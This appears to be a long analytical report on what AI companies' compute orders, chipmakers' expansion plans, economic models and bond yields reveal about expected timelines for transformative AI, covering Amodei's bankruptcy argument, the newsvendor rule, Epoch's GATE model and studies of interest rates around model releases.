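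Amodei said Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year and was running at roughly $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To be ready, Anthropic would have to commit to $1 trillion of compute a year, or $5 trillion over five years. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, no hedge could save the company from bankruptcy. Fivefold annual growth instead of tenfold, or a one-year delay, would also bankrupt it, he said.

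Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run a real country of geniuses. If JPMorgan or Moderna didn't want to hire the geniuses, they could start their own companies or work on better AI. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion of compute a year would bring substantially more than $300 billion would. Patel answered that it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. He added that even on the slowest version of Amodei's forecast, Anthropic should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029, since human wages come to about $50 trillion a year.

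Amodei then argued that the industry as a whole was already building on that scale. He estimated how much capacity it was adding each year, and put the cost at $10–15 billion per gigawatt per year. Multiplying the two gives the last column:

| Year | Capacity added | Yearly cost of that capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10–15 GW | $100–225 billion |
| 2027 | 30–40 GW | $300–600 billion |
| 2028 | 100 GW | $1–1.5 trillion |
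| 2029 | 300 GW | $3–4.5 trillion |

### Does Amodei's answer hold up?

The industry figures don't help him much. They add up to at least 430 GW from 2027 to 2029, but Rystad Energy expects the United States to add 121 GW in the four years from 2027 to 2030. For both to be right, the rest of the world would have to build more than twice as much as the US, which is hard to believe.

When Patel suggested that Anthropic might have 10 GW by 2027 or 2028, costing about $100 billion a year, Amodei said the numbers were too small. Anthropic's later filing lists obligations that average $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030. Patel's guess looks close so far, though the company can still sign more contracts.

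Amodei's claim about bankruptcy is stronger, though his first example exaggerates the risk. A company with $800 billion of revenue and a $1 trillion compute bill would lose $200 billion a year, before its other costs. That is a huge loss, but a company growing that fast could probably raise the money.

A delay of one year is much more dangerous. Revenue would then start 2028 at a rate of $100 billion a year and end it at $1 trillion. With steady growth, Anthropic would take in about $390 billion during the year and owe $1 trillion, leaving a gap of about $610 billion. With fivefold growth, the gap would be about $380 billion. Even after its share offering in November 2026, Anthropic had only around $211 billion.

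If growth continued, Anthropic would become very profitable soon after that bad year. Lenders who were sure of this would cover the $610 billion, so Anthropic would go bankrupt only if the revenue came late and its lenders had stopped expecting it. How much compute Anthropic can safely order therefore depends on its lenders' beliefs as well as its own.

Anthropic could also rent out compute it didn't need, as SpaceX did with Colossus 1. This would work well if Anthropic had lost customers to a rival, because the rival would need more chips. But if AI revenue came late for the whole industry, everyone would have spare compute at once and rents would collapse. An error about timelines would probably affect everyone, so Amodei is right to treat it as hard to hedge.

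Patel's suggestion that the geniuses could do AI research doesn't solve the problem, because suppliers want to be paid in money. Amodei also argued that research has diminishing returns, which he described as logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in compute produces the same improvement. Raising research spending from $50 billion to $70 billion would then produce about 15% of that improvement, while raising it from $300 billion to $1 trillion would produce about 52%. Forgoing the larger gain would be a substantial loss if, as Patel put it, the diminishing returns on a genius could still be "quite high".

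Amodei is also less certain about the technology than the exchange suggests. Elsewhere in the interview he called the one-to-three-year forecast "more like a 50/50 thing", and put the chance within ten years at about 90%. So he saw perhaps an even chance that the geniuses wouldn't exist by early 2029, and the revenue would come later still. With those odds, ordering $1 trillion of compute a year for 2027 would be a poor bet even for a company that could survive losing the money. Patel's objection is stronger for 2029 and 2030, because Amodei found it hard to imagine that the industry wouldn't have trillions in revenue before 2030.

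Patel said Amodei's position seemed compatible with trillions of dollars of value being ten years away. Amodei answered that this was not his view. He may well be sincere, but outsiders can't confirm it from Anthropic's orders, because a company with ten-year timelines and fast-growing sales could have placed the same ones. They also can't tell whether Anthropic was unwilling to order more or unable to, since few suppliers in early 2026 would have accepted its promise to pay $5 trillion.

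### How much to order when demand is uncertain

Operations research has a standard answer to this kind of problem, called the newsvendor rule after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Let c_u be the cost of having one unit too few and c_o the cost of having one too many. If F is the probability that demand will be no higher than the current order, one more unit saves c_u with probability 1 − F and wastes c_o with probability F. It is worth adding units until the two are equal, which happens when

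F = c_u / (c_u + c_o).

The buyer should therefore order for that quantile of demand. If a shortage and an excess cost the same, the fraction is 1/2 and the buyer orders for median demand. If an excess costs four times as much as a shortage, the fraction is 1/5, so the buyer orders for the 20th percentile and expects to run short four times out of five.

This rule fits Patel and Amodei's disagreement well, although neither mentioned it. In an invented example, a company sees a 70% chance that its compute could support $1 trillion of revenue and a 30% chance that demand will stop at $300 billion. Each unit of excess compute costs it four times as much as each unit of shortage. Under the rule, the company orders only enough compute for the 20th percentile of demand, which is $300 billion, although it thinks $1 trillion is more than twice as likely. For each unit beyond the $300 billion level,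 the expected gain is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and the expected loss is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2.

The company would order enough compute for $1 trillion of demand only if it thought the chance of that much demand was above 80%. At 79%, it would place the same order as a company that was certain demand would stop at $300 billion. An outsider who sees the smaller order learns only that the buyer's probability is below 80%.

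The four-to-one ratio is an assumption, and Amodei's own numbers give a ratio closer to two to one. In a simplified example, he supposed that Anthropic spends $100 billion on compute, half to serve customers and half for training, and that the customers' half supports $150 billion of revenue. Each dollar of compute the company lacks for customers loses it $3 of revenue and saves it $1, for a net cost of $2. An unused dollar of compute costs at most $1. If it costs the full $1, the fraction is 2/3, and the company should order for the 67th percentile.

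If every dollar of compute spent on serving customers also requires a dollar of compute for training, the two dollars together earn $3. The company then loses 50 cents of profit for each dollar of compute it is short, and the fraction falls to 1/3. But in the example with a 70% chance of $1 trillion, both the 33rd and the 67th percentile are $1 trillion, so the company should place the larger order under either assumption. Amodei also pointed out that spare compute goes to research, which further reduces the loss from buying too much.

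Ordinary profit margins therefore can't justify ordering for $300 billion when $1 trillion is that likely, but the fear of bankruptcy can, because shareholders would lose the whole company as well as the money spent on unused chips. The newsvendor rule handles this badly because it treats every unit of excess as equally costly, whereas a company can absorb some losses with little harm until one more failed order bankrupts it.

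### The same belief with a different bank balance

Suppose two companies both see a 30% chance that demand will stop at $300 billion, and neither will accept a 30% risk of bankruptcy. The first could survive a loss of $100 billion and the second a loss of $500 billion. If they have no other costs, the first can order up to $400 billion of compute and the second up to $800 billion, even though they hold the same belief about AI.

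Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, compared Anthropic's plan to spend $50 billion on American infrastructure with the far larger sums that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned to spend in 2026 alone. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, since the $50 billion was not tied to a single year and the company rents most of its compute. Amodei said Anthropic was buying an amount comparable to what the biggest players were buying.

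But Amazon, Alphabet and Meta can lose far more without failing, because they would still have income from retail, advertising and ordinary cloud services. Ranking AI companies' timelines by the size of their orders would therefore mostly measure their ability to survive a mistake. Amodei thought that some rivals hadn't "written down the spreadsheet". If so, their larger orders may reflect carelessness as well as confidence or wealth.

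A small compute order is stronger evidence of a company's expectations when the company could afford a much larger one. If a firm that could safely order $800 billion of compute orders $200 billion, the risk of bankruptcy doesn't explain the smaller order. The firm may doubt that there will be enough demand, or it may be unable to get more chips and power. The order is evidence of its expectations only in the first case.

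### An economic model that would spend $25 trillion

Some economic calculations suggest that the world should be spending far more than any company does. *GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's model of how AI automation and the economy affect each other. In the model, investment in chips and research increases the compute available for AI, the added compute lets AI do more kinds of work, and the extra output pays for further investment. The model calculates the path of spending that makes people's consumption over time as valuable as possible.

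With the model's default settings, the optimal amount to invest in AI in 2025 alone was $25 trillion, or about 24% of world output. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) explains that the figure is so high mainly because workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year. If AI could do all their work, it would be worth spending an enormous amount to reach that point a little sooner. The four big cloud companies' capex plans for 2026 are about 3% of the $25 trillion.

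The gap could mean that investors don't believe in transformative AI, but it could also arise because GATE models the choices of a benevolent planner rather than a company. The planner controls the spending of the whole economy and, in the basic version, knows exactly what AI will be able to do. It can't go bankrupt, and it counts every benefit to society, while an AI company counts only what customers pay it.

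Potlogea and Ho tried to make the model more realistic. When they assumed that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, the initial investment barely changed. They then assumed that investors see a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it could automate everything. Investment fell to about 15% of world output, which is still around $16 trillion.

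That uncertainty is milder than it looks. In the default run, the economy may already be growing by more than 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks, so even the bad outcome might involve exceptionally fast growth. The test leaves out the possibility that worries most investors, that AI stays useful but changes the economy much less.

Potlogea and Ho suggest other reasons why nobody spends $25 trillion, including future regulation, taxes on AI profits and the cost of robots for physical work, but admit they don't know which matters most. They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, even though they call the model's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. That forecast comes from the same simulation as the $25 trillion figure, so it would be odd to reject one and rely heavily on the other.

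Other researchers at Epoch AI call the $25 trillion result dubious. They argue that investors would increase spending about tenfold at a time and check the returns before going further, because a failed thousandfold increase would be a colossal waste. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

Spending in stages is less attractive to a company with short timelines. A company that expects transformative AI in 20 years loses little by waiting a year for results, but one that expects it in two years could miss half the time it has left. Committing to all the stages at once, with the company's own money and no right to cancel, would therefore be much better evidence of short timelines than buying the same amount in stages. Anthropic's SpaceX contract is not such a commitment, because Anthropic can leave it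 at short notice.

The economist Ben Golub reviewed GATE favourably, but noted that its use of a planner leaves out how real markets distort investment. He explained that, apart from research spillovers, sufficiently complete markets would reach the planner's solution. Those markets would have to include insurance against AI arriving late, and no insurer could offer Anthropic enough of it, so the company may invest less than the planner would. Golub added that companies may also overinvest if they expect the winner to take most of the profit.

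Golub also questions GATE's use of one fixed number for how much the tasks that AI can't yet do hold back the rest of the economy. He expects the relationship between human and AI work to change as AI improves, so he thinks many of the model's predictions could be fragile. *GATE* lists other simplifications, such as leaving out the supply of data.

GATE is most useful as an upper limit on spending. It estimates how much humanity might spend if it could act as one buyer and knew that AI could do every job. A company with the same expectation would spend only a small fraction of that, because it couldn't borrow the rest and the factories to make that many chips don't exist.

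### What do delivery dates and contract lengths reveal?

In January 2025, OpenAI announced its Stargate programme, which planned to invest $500 billion by 2029. Some observers thought this contradicted the company's talk of AGI within a few years. They argued that if transformative AI arrived in 2027, the decisive events would be over before much of the compute was ready, so a company that expected this should have wanted fewer chips, delivered sooner.

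The usual reply is that the company may be hedging. It can think transformative AI is most likely to arrive in 2027 and still take 2032 seriously. If it arrives later, compute for 2029 would be valuable, and a company that had ordered none would fall behind.

In the earlier example, the buyer needed a 40% chance of success to justify a $10 billion order that would earn a $15 billion profit if it succeeded. Suppose the data centre opens in 2029 and is worthless if transformative AI arrives first, but certain to succeed otherwise. The buyer would then go ahead even if it saw up to a 60% chance that transformative AI would arrive before the data centre opened.

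Even that limit disappears if the compute would still be useful after transformative AI arrives, which seems likely. Each extra data centre could run more copies of the AI, and those copies could be worth far more than today's models. A firm sure of transformative AI in 2027 might then want as much capacity as possible in 2029. On this view, late delivery is almost no evidence against short timelines.

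The meaning of an announced date also matters. According to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company committed in 2025 to "securing" 10 GW by 2029, and Stargate's compute was always going to arrive in stages, as the working buildings at Abilene show. People who thought the whole project would switch on in 2029 misunderstood the plan.

The announcement also shouldn't have changed many forecasts. *Stargate AI-1* quotes Yusuf Mahmood, who wrote that a $500 billion project finishing by 2029 was consistent with Epoch AI's earlier estimates of how scaling could continue to 2030.

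Contract length is even harder to interpret, because landlords and lenders want long leases for their own reasons. They need many years of rent to recover the cost of a building, so a tenant that wants a site in 2028 may have to agree to pay rent in 2045. Anthropic has obligations that run to 2045, but they don't necessarily mean that it expects the world to look fairly ordinary for another two decades, especially since about half of the money is due by the end of 2030.

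A company that expects transformative AI soon may mind a long lease less than other tenants do. If transformative AI makes it immensely rich in 2029, the rent for 2040 will be trivial. If AI disappoints, the company may have gone bankrupt or renegotiated the lease long before 2040. A sceptical company with a healthy ordinary business would worry more, because it would expect to pay the rent every year.

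Outsiders could learn more from how much extra a company pays to get compute sooner. If a landlord offered the same capacity for 2027 or 2029, a buyer with short timelines should pay much more for the earlier date. The premium that Anthropic pays for short-term compute is weak evidence of short timelines, because Anthropic had customers waiting. A similar premium paid purely for research would be stronger evidence. Companies rarely publish the alternatives they turned down, so outsiders usually can't measure the premium.

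### Anthropic runs short of compute

Anthropic soon grew faster than Amodei had cautiously planned for. Its revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Tripling every quarter would multiply revenue by about 80 in a year, but the company had planned for tenfold growth, as Amodei told Bloomberg in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), published in June. By then there were reports of strained servers, unreliable service and users reaching their usage limits.

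Amodei denied that Anthropic had bought too little compute by any reasonable standard. He said planning for 80-fold growth would have been irrational, because a company that planned for 80-fold growth but grew only tenfold would have an eighth of the revenue it needed. He had made the same argument to Patel, and here he applied it to a mistake in the other direction.

His two accounts don't quite match, though. In February he told Patel that Anthropic's purchases would cover strong growth but not "the full 10x a year". In June he said the company had been planning for tenfold growth in compute. Perhaps Anthropic planned for tenfold growth and deliberately contracted for less, or perhaps he was speaking loosely. If the February account is right, the company would have run short even if revenue had grown only as fast as before.

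He was right that the burst couldn't last. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, a rate that would multiply it by 4.7 over a year. If it grows as much again in the fourth, it will reach an annual rate of about $100 billion, almost exactly what tenfold growth from $10 billion would have produced. Planning for tenfold growth was reasonable for the year as a whole, but the customers came months earlier than planned.

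A company that orders for the 20th percentile of demand should run short in most years, so the shortage doesn't show that Anthropic planned badly. It also doesn't show that Anthropic had long timelines when it placed the orders. By Amodei's account, the company saw that demand might be much higher and chose to risk a shortage rather than bankruptcy.

Revenue forecasts can mislead in the same way. In a discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, a commenter pointed out that Anthropic expected only $34.5 billion of revenue in 2027, and OpenAI only $100–120 billion in 2029, which seemed far too low for companies that expected AGI by 2027. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was already earning at twice the rate it had forecast for 2027. Its forecast had underestimated demand and did not necessarily reflect its executives' hopes for the technology. But the growth came from selling AI that fell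 short of a "country of geniuses", so it doesn't confirm the executives' timelines either.

Amodei also told Bloomberg that a company with enough demand can always get more compute, and that it "might just take a month or two". This seems to conflict with his explanation in February, because if compute were always available that quickly, Anthropic would have little need to order one or two years ahead and could avoid most of the risk he described to Patel.

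A company can take over existing chips within weeks if it pays their owner enough, as Anthropic did when it signed with SpaceX. But new data centres take years to build, so the industry as a whole can't expand that quickly.

A small advance order reveals even less about what a company expects from AI if the company can buy more compute at short notice. In Amodei's simplified example, each missing dollar of compute for customers cost Anthropic $2 of profit. If Anthropic could buy that compute late for $1.50, the shortage would cost it only the extra 50 cents. The newsvendor fraction would fall from 2/3 to 1/3, so the company should order less in advance even though its beliefs about AI haven't changed.

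Anthropic's orders grew rapidly after the shortage, and by November its obligations had reached about $900 billion. It may have become more confident about transformative AI in those months, but that isn't needed to explain the larger orders. Its revenue had risen almost sevenfold since January and its share offering had added to its cash, so it could survive a much larger mistake than in February.

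## Do chipmakers and financial markets share the beliefs that the announcements suggest?

Chipmakers' spending suggests that they expect strong demand for AI into the 2030s, but they base much of that expectation on what AI companies tell them. Bond investors form their views more independently. A standard theory predicts that long-term interest rates would be much higher if investors were confident that transformative AI was near. Rates are not that high, although economists disagree about whether the theory is right.

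Chipmakers and investors are useful checks on the announcements because they risk their own money. A chipmaker that overbuilds is left with a half-empty factory for years. A pension fund that buys 30-year government bonds has no AI model to promote, and it loses money if it misjudges the economy. Chipmakers are less neutral, since they profit when people expect AI to grow.

### What TSMC and SK Hynix are building

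TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures chips that other companies design, and its chairman, C.C. Wei, says that every AI customer works with it. In October 2026, TSMC raised its forecast of sales growth for the year from slightly over 40% to 44% but left its capex plan at $60–64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The unchanged plan is less cautious than it sounds, because TSMC had spent only $40.64 billion in the first nine months, according to UDN's *台積今年資本支出不變* (2026). To meet the plan, it has to spend at least $19 billion in the last quarter, over 40% more than its average for the first three.

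TSMC also expects to spend significantly more in 2026–2028 than in the previous three years. It has nearly 20 plants under way, 13 of them in Taiwan, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026). The company usually stops adding capacity for a generation of chips once it reaches its target, but demand for its 3-nanometre chips exceeded its expectations, so it is building another plant for them in Tainan. It plans to more than double its capacity for newer 2-nanometre chips in 2027.

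Some of TSMC's announcements are harder to interpret. In July it raised its planned US investment by $100 billion (Chen, 2026, *TSMC boosts US investment by US$100B*), and in November its board approved a $40.9 billion budget (UDN, 2026, *台積電核准1.34兆元資本預算 建廠與擴充產能*). Neither amount should be added to the $60–64 billion, because all three may cover some of the same plants.

The South Korean company SK Hynix supplies almost half of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which AI processors need to get data quickly enough. In its largest announcement, in June 2026, it promised to spend 1,100 trillion won (about $710 billion) at three Korean sites over the coming decades. Wang (2026), in *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*, reported that even this faster schedule would not meet the demand the company projected.

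A month later the company put its 2026 capex in the high-40-trillion-won range and made no commitment to new plants in the US or Japan (Hsiao, 2026, *SK Hynix keeps US and Japan expansion options open*). At that pace, spending 1,100 trillion won would take more than 20 years. In August SK Hynix committed $38.1 billion to new plants at Yongin and Cheongju (Lilly, 2026, *SK Hynix Bets $38B On New Fabs*). That is about 5% of the June figure.

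By October, SK Hynix had sold out of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and ordinary memory until 2029 and expected the shortage to last through 2030, according to The Business Times' *SK Hynix unveils US$75 billion shareholder return plan after posting record profit* (2026). Customers wanted twice as much HBM as it could supply. But its long-term contracts cover only a little over half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, so some of the memory it describes as sold out may be covered only by weaker commitments.

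SK Hynix could afford to build faster, since it plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, roughly twice its capital spending. But much of that money comes from selling shares in Kioxia, another memory maker, according to NDTV Profit's *SK Hynix's Profit Surge, $45 Billion Payout Fuel AI Rally* (2026), so the payout doesn't necessarily mean SK Hynix has run out of projects worth funding.

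### How this compares with the AI companies' plans

For the industry to add 300 GW of capacity in 2029, as Amodei estimated, yearly additions would have to grow 20- to 30-fold in three years. The suppliers' growth is much slower:

| Measure | Growth in one year |
|---|---|
| Capacity added worldwide, Amodei's estimate for 2026–2029 | 2.7 to 3.1 times |
| US capacity scheduled, 2026 to 2027, as counted by Goldman Sachs | 2.7 times |
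| TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity, 2026 to 2027 | More than 2 times |
| TSMC's sales, 2025 to 2026 | 1.44 times |
| SK Hynix's spending on capacity, 2025 to 2026 | About 1.3 times |

The last figure comes from Inc. Russia (2026), which reports at least $30 billion in 2026 after about $23 billion in 2025.

These measures aren't strictly comparable. TSMC's sales include phone chips and reflect changes in price, and a chipmaker's spending takes a year or more to add capacity. AI can also grow faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of it. TSMC is converting some 5-nanometre lines to 3-nanometre chips, and SK Hynix has moved production from ordinary memory to HBM. But conversion can't continue indefinitely. If TSMC's total sales kept growing at 44% a year, they would only triple in three years.

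The new Tainan plant should start production in the first half of 2028, about a year and a half after TSMC announced it. At that pace, chipmakers still have until about the end of 2027 to begin work on plants that could supply chips in 2029. If Amodei's 300 GW is realistic, their spending should rise very steeply in 2027. SK Hynix has promised a significant increase that year but has not said how much.

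### Why a supplier might build less than its customers want

A chipmaker can be sure that demand will last and still prefer to keep supply short. Suppose a memory maker sells 100 chips at $10 each, and each costs $2 to make, so it earns $800. If it made 120 chips and the price fell to $8, it would earn $720, before paying for a new factory. SK Hynix kept 80% of its revenue as operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, so it has little reason to end the shortage quickly.

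This works only if rivals hold back too. Wei said TSMC would not "leave food on the table for others", which suggests he worries about losing business if TSMC builds too little. But customers don't pay for an idle plant, which gives them one more reason to exaggerate their needs.

Even a chipmaker that wanted to expand much faster might not be able to. UDN's *台積電重申今年資本支出600-640億美元不變 續估三年投資高於過去* (2026) reports that TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said chipmaking machines were in short supply. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, will also adopt the most expensive new lithography machines only when they are mature and cost-effective.

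Slow expansion is therefore weak evidence that chipmakers doubt short timelines. Fast expansion is also weak evidence that they believe in them, because TSMC can use its plants to make processors for phones and ordinary servers if demand for AI chips falls short.

Chipmakers' confidence also depends partly on the AI companies' forecasts. At TSMC's shareholder meeting in June, Wei was unsure when investment would level off, but said he was confident in TSMC's growth because of forecasts from its customers and from their customers, according to TechNews' *台積電股東會》魏哲家：不確定何時是投資高原期，對公司未來成長深具信心* (2026). If OpenAI's forecast persuades Nvidia to order more chips, and that order persuades TSMC to build a plant, then the order and the plant are both based on OpenAI's forecast.

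TSMC checks some of what it hears. It considers the cloud companies' finances and power supplies, and it sent teams to the United States to see how far their data centres had progressed. NOWnews reports that the teams found the companies well prepared. Their findings are useful evidence that the data centres will open, but site visits can't show when AI will transform the economy.

Shareholders were less confident than the chipmakers. SK Hynix's shares rose about 11% after its October results but remained almost 50% below their peak earlier in the year, according to Inc. Russia. Investors worried about data-centre delays and whether AI spending would pay off. Those worries concern profits over the next few years. Share prices are also hard to use as a measure of AI timelines, because fast growth would raise companies' profits but could also raise interest rates, which would make future profits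 worth less today.

### What interest rates should do before transformative AI

Economists have therefore looked at bonds instead. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and some will want to borrow, so borrowers have to offer lenders a higher rate. Fear of catastrophe should also raise rates, because people who expect humanity to die out have little reason to save.

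The simplest version of the argument uses a formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer to consume now rather than later, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) sets ρ to 1% and σ to 1. With 1% growth, the real rate is 1% + 1% = 2%. The paper defines transformative AI that goes well as 30% growth, which gives a real rate of 31%. A risk of extinction raises ρ, so a 10% risk each year would add roughly ten percentage points to the real rate.

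Investors don't have to be certain for rates to rise, but moderate probabilities have a surprisingly small effect. Suppose consumption grows by 1% a year for 20 years. If transformative AI then arrives, it grows by 30% a year for the next ten; otherwise it continues at 1%. With the same ρ and σ, the real yield on a 30-year bond, or the yearly return to someone who buys it today, would be:

| Chance of transformative AI in 20 years | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
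|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 90% | 8.2% |
| 100% | 11.0% |

If transformative AI made people about 17 times as rich, they would care little about the money from a bond. Investors would therefore buy bonds mainly for the futures in which it doesn't arrive, and a 10% chance that it does would hardly affect bond prices. Under these assumptions, a low long-term interest rate is good evidence that investors aren't confident of transformative AI within 20 years, but it doesn't rule out that they see a 10% chance.

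In 2023, real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. In March 2026, Halperin discussed on a Mercatus Center podcast why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't yet showing up in interest rates (*Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

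The three economists also tested the theory on past data, including surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. When forecasters expected faster growth, real interest rates tended to be higher. But the differences in expected growth were ordinary, and nobody has data on what happens to rates when people expect 30% growth.

### Why rates might stay low anyway

If AI makes the future more uncertain, people may save more in case things go badly. Chow and colleagues account for this in a longer version of their formula by subtracting a term for uncertainty. When σ is 1, this term is half the variance of growth. If investors expected 10% growth with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the term would lower the real rate from 11% to 6.5%.

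The gains from AI may also go to people who don't set the price of safe bonds. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, modelled an economy in which AI automates most human labour. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. Owners of risky assets become richer, while other people expect their work to lose value and save to protect themselves.

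Small changes to such models can reverse the result. In Maresca's earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people compete to become wealthy before transformative AI arrives, which pushes interest rates up.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of economic growth on saving depends on the kind of growth. If growth came mainly as products that don't exist yet, such as treatments for ageing, people might want money later as badly as they do now and keep saving. Chow and colleagues accept that this could happen, but point out that fear of extinction would still raise rates. Even that effect depends on how people behave, because someone who plans only for the futures in which they survive will save as usual.

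Because of these objections, low interest rates are only moderate evidence against short timelines. They are stronger evidence that investors in general are not sure of transformative AI than that investors don't take it seriously.

### Bond yields around new AI models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests how bond investors react to news about AI. Its first version covered 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 on which a leading lab released a major model. If the news made investors expect faster growth, yields should have risen. Instead, *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) reports that yields on 10-, 20- and 30-year US government bonds typically fell by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points). MIT Sloan mistakenly described this as a fall in bond prices, which rise when yields fall.

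A revised version from July 2026 covers 30 release dates for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. It measures how yields changed over two windows, which run from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after and from 30 before to 30 after. Yields again fell by more than ten basis points on average at some maturities. The fall began before the releases, perhaps because outside testers had already seen some of the models.

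To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi replaced the real dates with random ones from the same year 5,000 times. After they corrected for testing many bonds at once, the p-value for the shorter window was 0.039, meaning random dates would produce a result as extreme about 4% of the time. For the longer window it was 0.132, too high to rule out chance by the usual standards.

They then divided the releases by whether the median Metaculus date for general AI moved earlier or later around the time of each release. It moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 that seemed to be good news for AI progress, with p-values of 0.007 and 0.040 for the two windows. The change in yields around the other 13 was not significant.

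The effect is hard to isolate because many of the releases are close together. Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, so the average trading day that year fell in nearly four of the longer windows. The statistical method can fully separate the overlapping effects only if every release affects yields in the same way, which is unlikely.

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because AI news appears to affect bonds with no direct connection to AI. They are much less sure what investors expect. In a simple model, each release lowers either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the first effect would add up to about 1.5 points, more than all the growth in Chow and colleagues' ordinary case. The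 simple model is therefore probably missing something.

One alternative is Maresca's. Another is that AI makes wealthy people richer and they put more of their savings into safe bonds. If either were right, share prices should probably have risen around the same releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest instead that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and so make its debt safer. The cost of insuring against a US default should then have fallen too, but it barely changed around the releases.

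The bond investor PIMCO, one of the large ones, thinks AI can speed up growth and still lower interest rates for some years. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* argues that people will save more as a precaution and that investors will expect healthier government finances. An investor with this view could buy bonds out of optimism about AI.

Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) builds on the original study's first version and is the closest thing to a replication. Yields fell after labs released closed models, which they keep on their own servers, but rose after releases of open models, which anyone can download. If the two effects partly cancel out, AI progress as a whole may have changed yields less than the original study suggests. The paper uses the same methods and many of the same dates, so it is not a fully independent test.

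Andrews and Farboodi cite no similar study of compute announcements. In such a study, a rise in yields after an announcement would be harder to interpret, because a company that borrows $100 billion for data centres competes with other borrowers and could push up interest rates even if nobody expected transformative AI.

### Can spending be turned into a probability of AGI?

David Cahn suggested comparing scientists' estimates of the probability of AGI with the probability implied by data-centre spending, which would be a more direct test. He didn't calculate the implied probability, but a simple version of the calculation shows what he would need to know.

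Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centres. They will earn back V if AGI arrives and W if AI remains an ordinary business. The project breaks even if the probability of AGI is (100 − W)/(V − W), with all amounts in billions of dollars:

| Earned back without AGI | Break-even chance if AGI pays $300 billion | Break-even chance if AGI pays $1,000 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | 23% | 6% |
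| $70 billion | 13% | 3% |
| $100 billion | 0% | 0% |

The same spending could therefore imply a minimum chance of AGI of 23%, or no minimum at all if ordinary AI sales cover the cost. Outsiders don't know V or W, and the company might think AGI is much more likely than the break-even figure.

Ordinary sales have grown a lot since 2025, when Cahn gave Anthropic's revenue as more than $5 billion a year. By the third quarter of 2026, it was running at about $68 billion a year. That growth weakens his claim, although he was writing about investments proposed for the next decade. At the time, people were discussing 100 or even 250 GW of data centres, which would cost $4.4 trillion or $11 trillion at Epoch AI's typical cost. Nobody had committed such sums, so the proposals are weak evidence of what buyers believed.

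A reader of his essay replied that ordinary AI could be worth over $3 trillion a year if it raised world output by 3% and cut wage costs by 1%. AI companies would have to capture about a fifth of that to match the 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. They might manage that, but the reader's percentages were guesses.

Total spending also combines companies with different aims. Cahn himself thought that Microsoft and Amazon were mainly trying to get more people to use existing AI, while Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave were betting on AGI. Microsoft and Amazon account for more than half of the four large companies' planned capex for 2026, so if Cahn is right, much of that spending is weak evidence about AGI.

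Wachter and Wachter attempt this kind of conversion more carefully in a 2026 model, which Andrews and Farboodi summarise. They combine the big technology companies' capex with industry forecasts and find that these imply high expected economic growth, with large uncertainty. Because they estimate growth instead of a probability of AGI, they don't have to decide what counts as AGI, but they still have to assume that the companies are investing sensibly.

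The scientists' side of Cahn's comparison has also changed. He cited GPT-5's modest improvement, when it was released in August 2025, as evidence that progress was slowing. Gemini 3 Pro came out about three months later, and its score on Humanity's Last Exam is hard to reconcile with a slowdown, although one test can't show when AGI will arrive.

Cahn also worried that heavy spending could delay AGI. The labs' salaries were drawing researchers out of PhD programmes and, he thought, concentrating too much talent on one approach. If he was right, the chance of AGI in the next 10 to 20 years could fall even as estimates based on capex rose.

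## How far does more compute bring forward AI capabilities?

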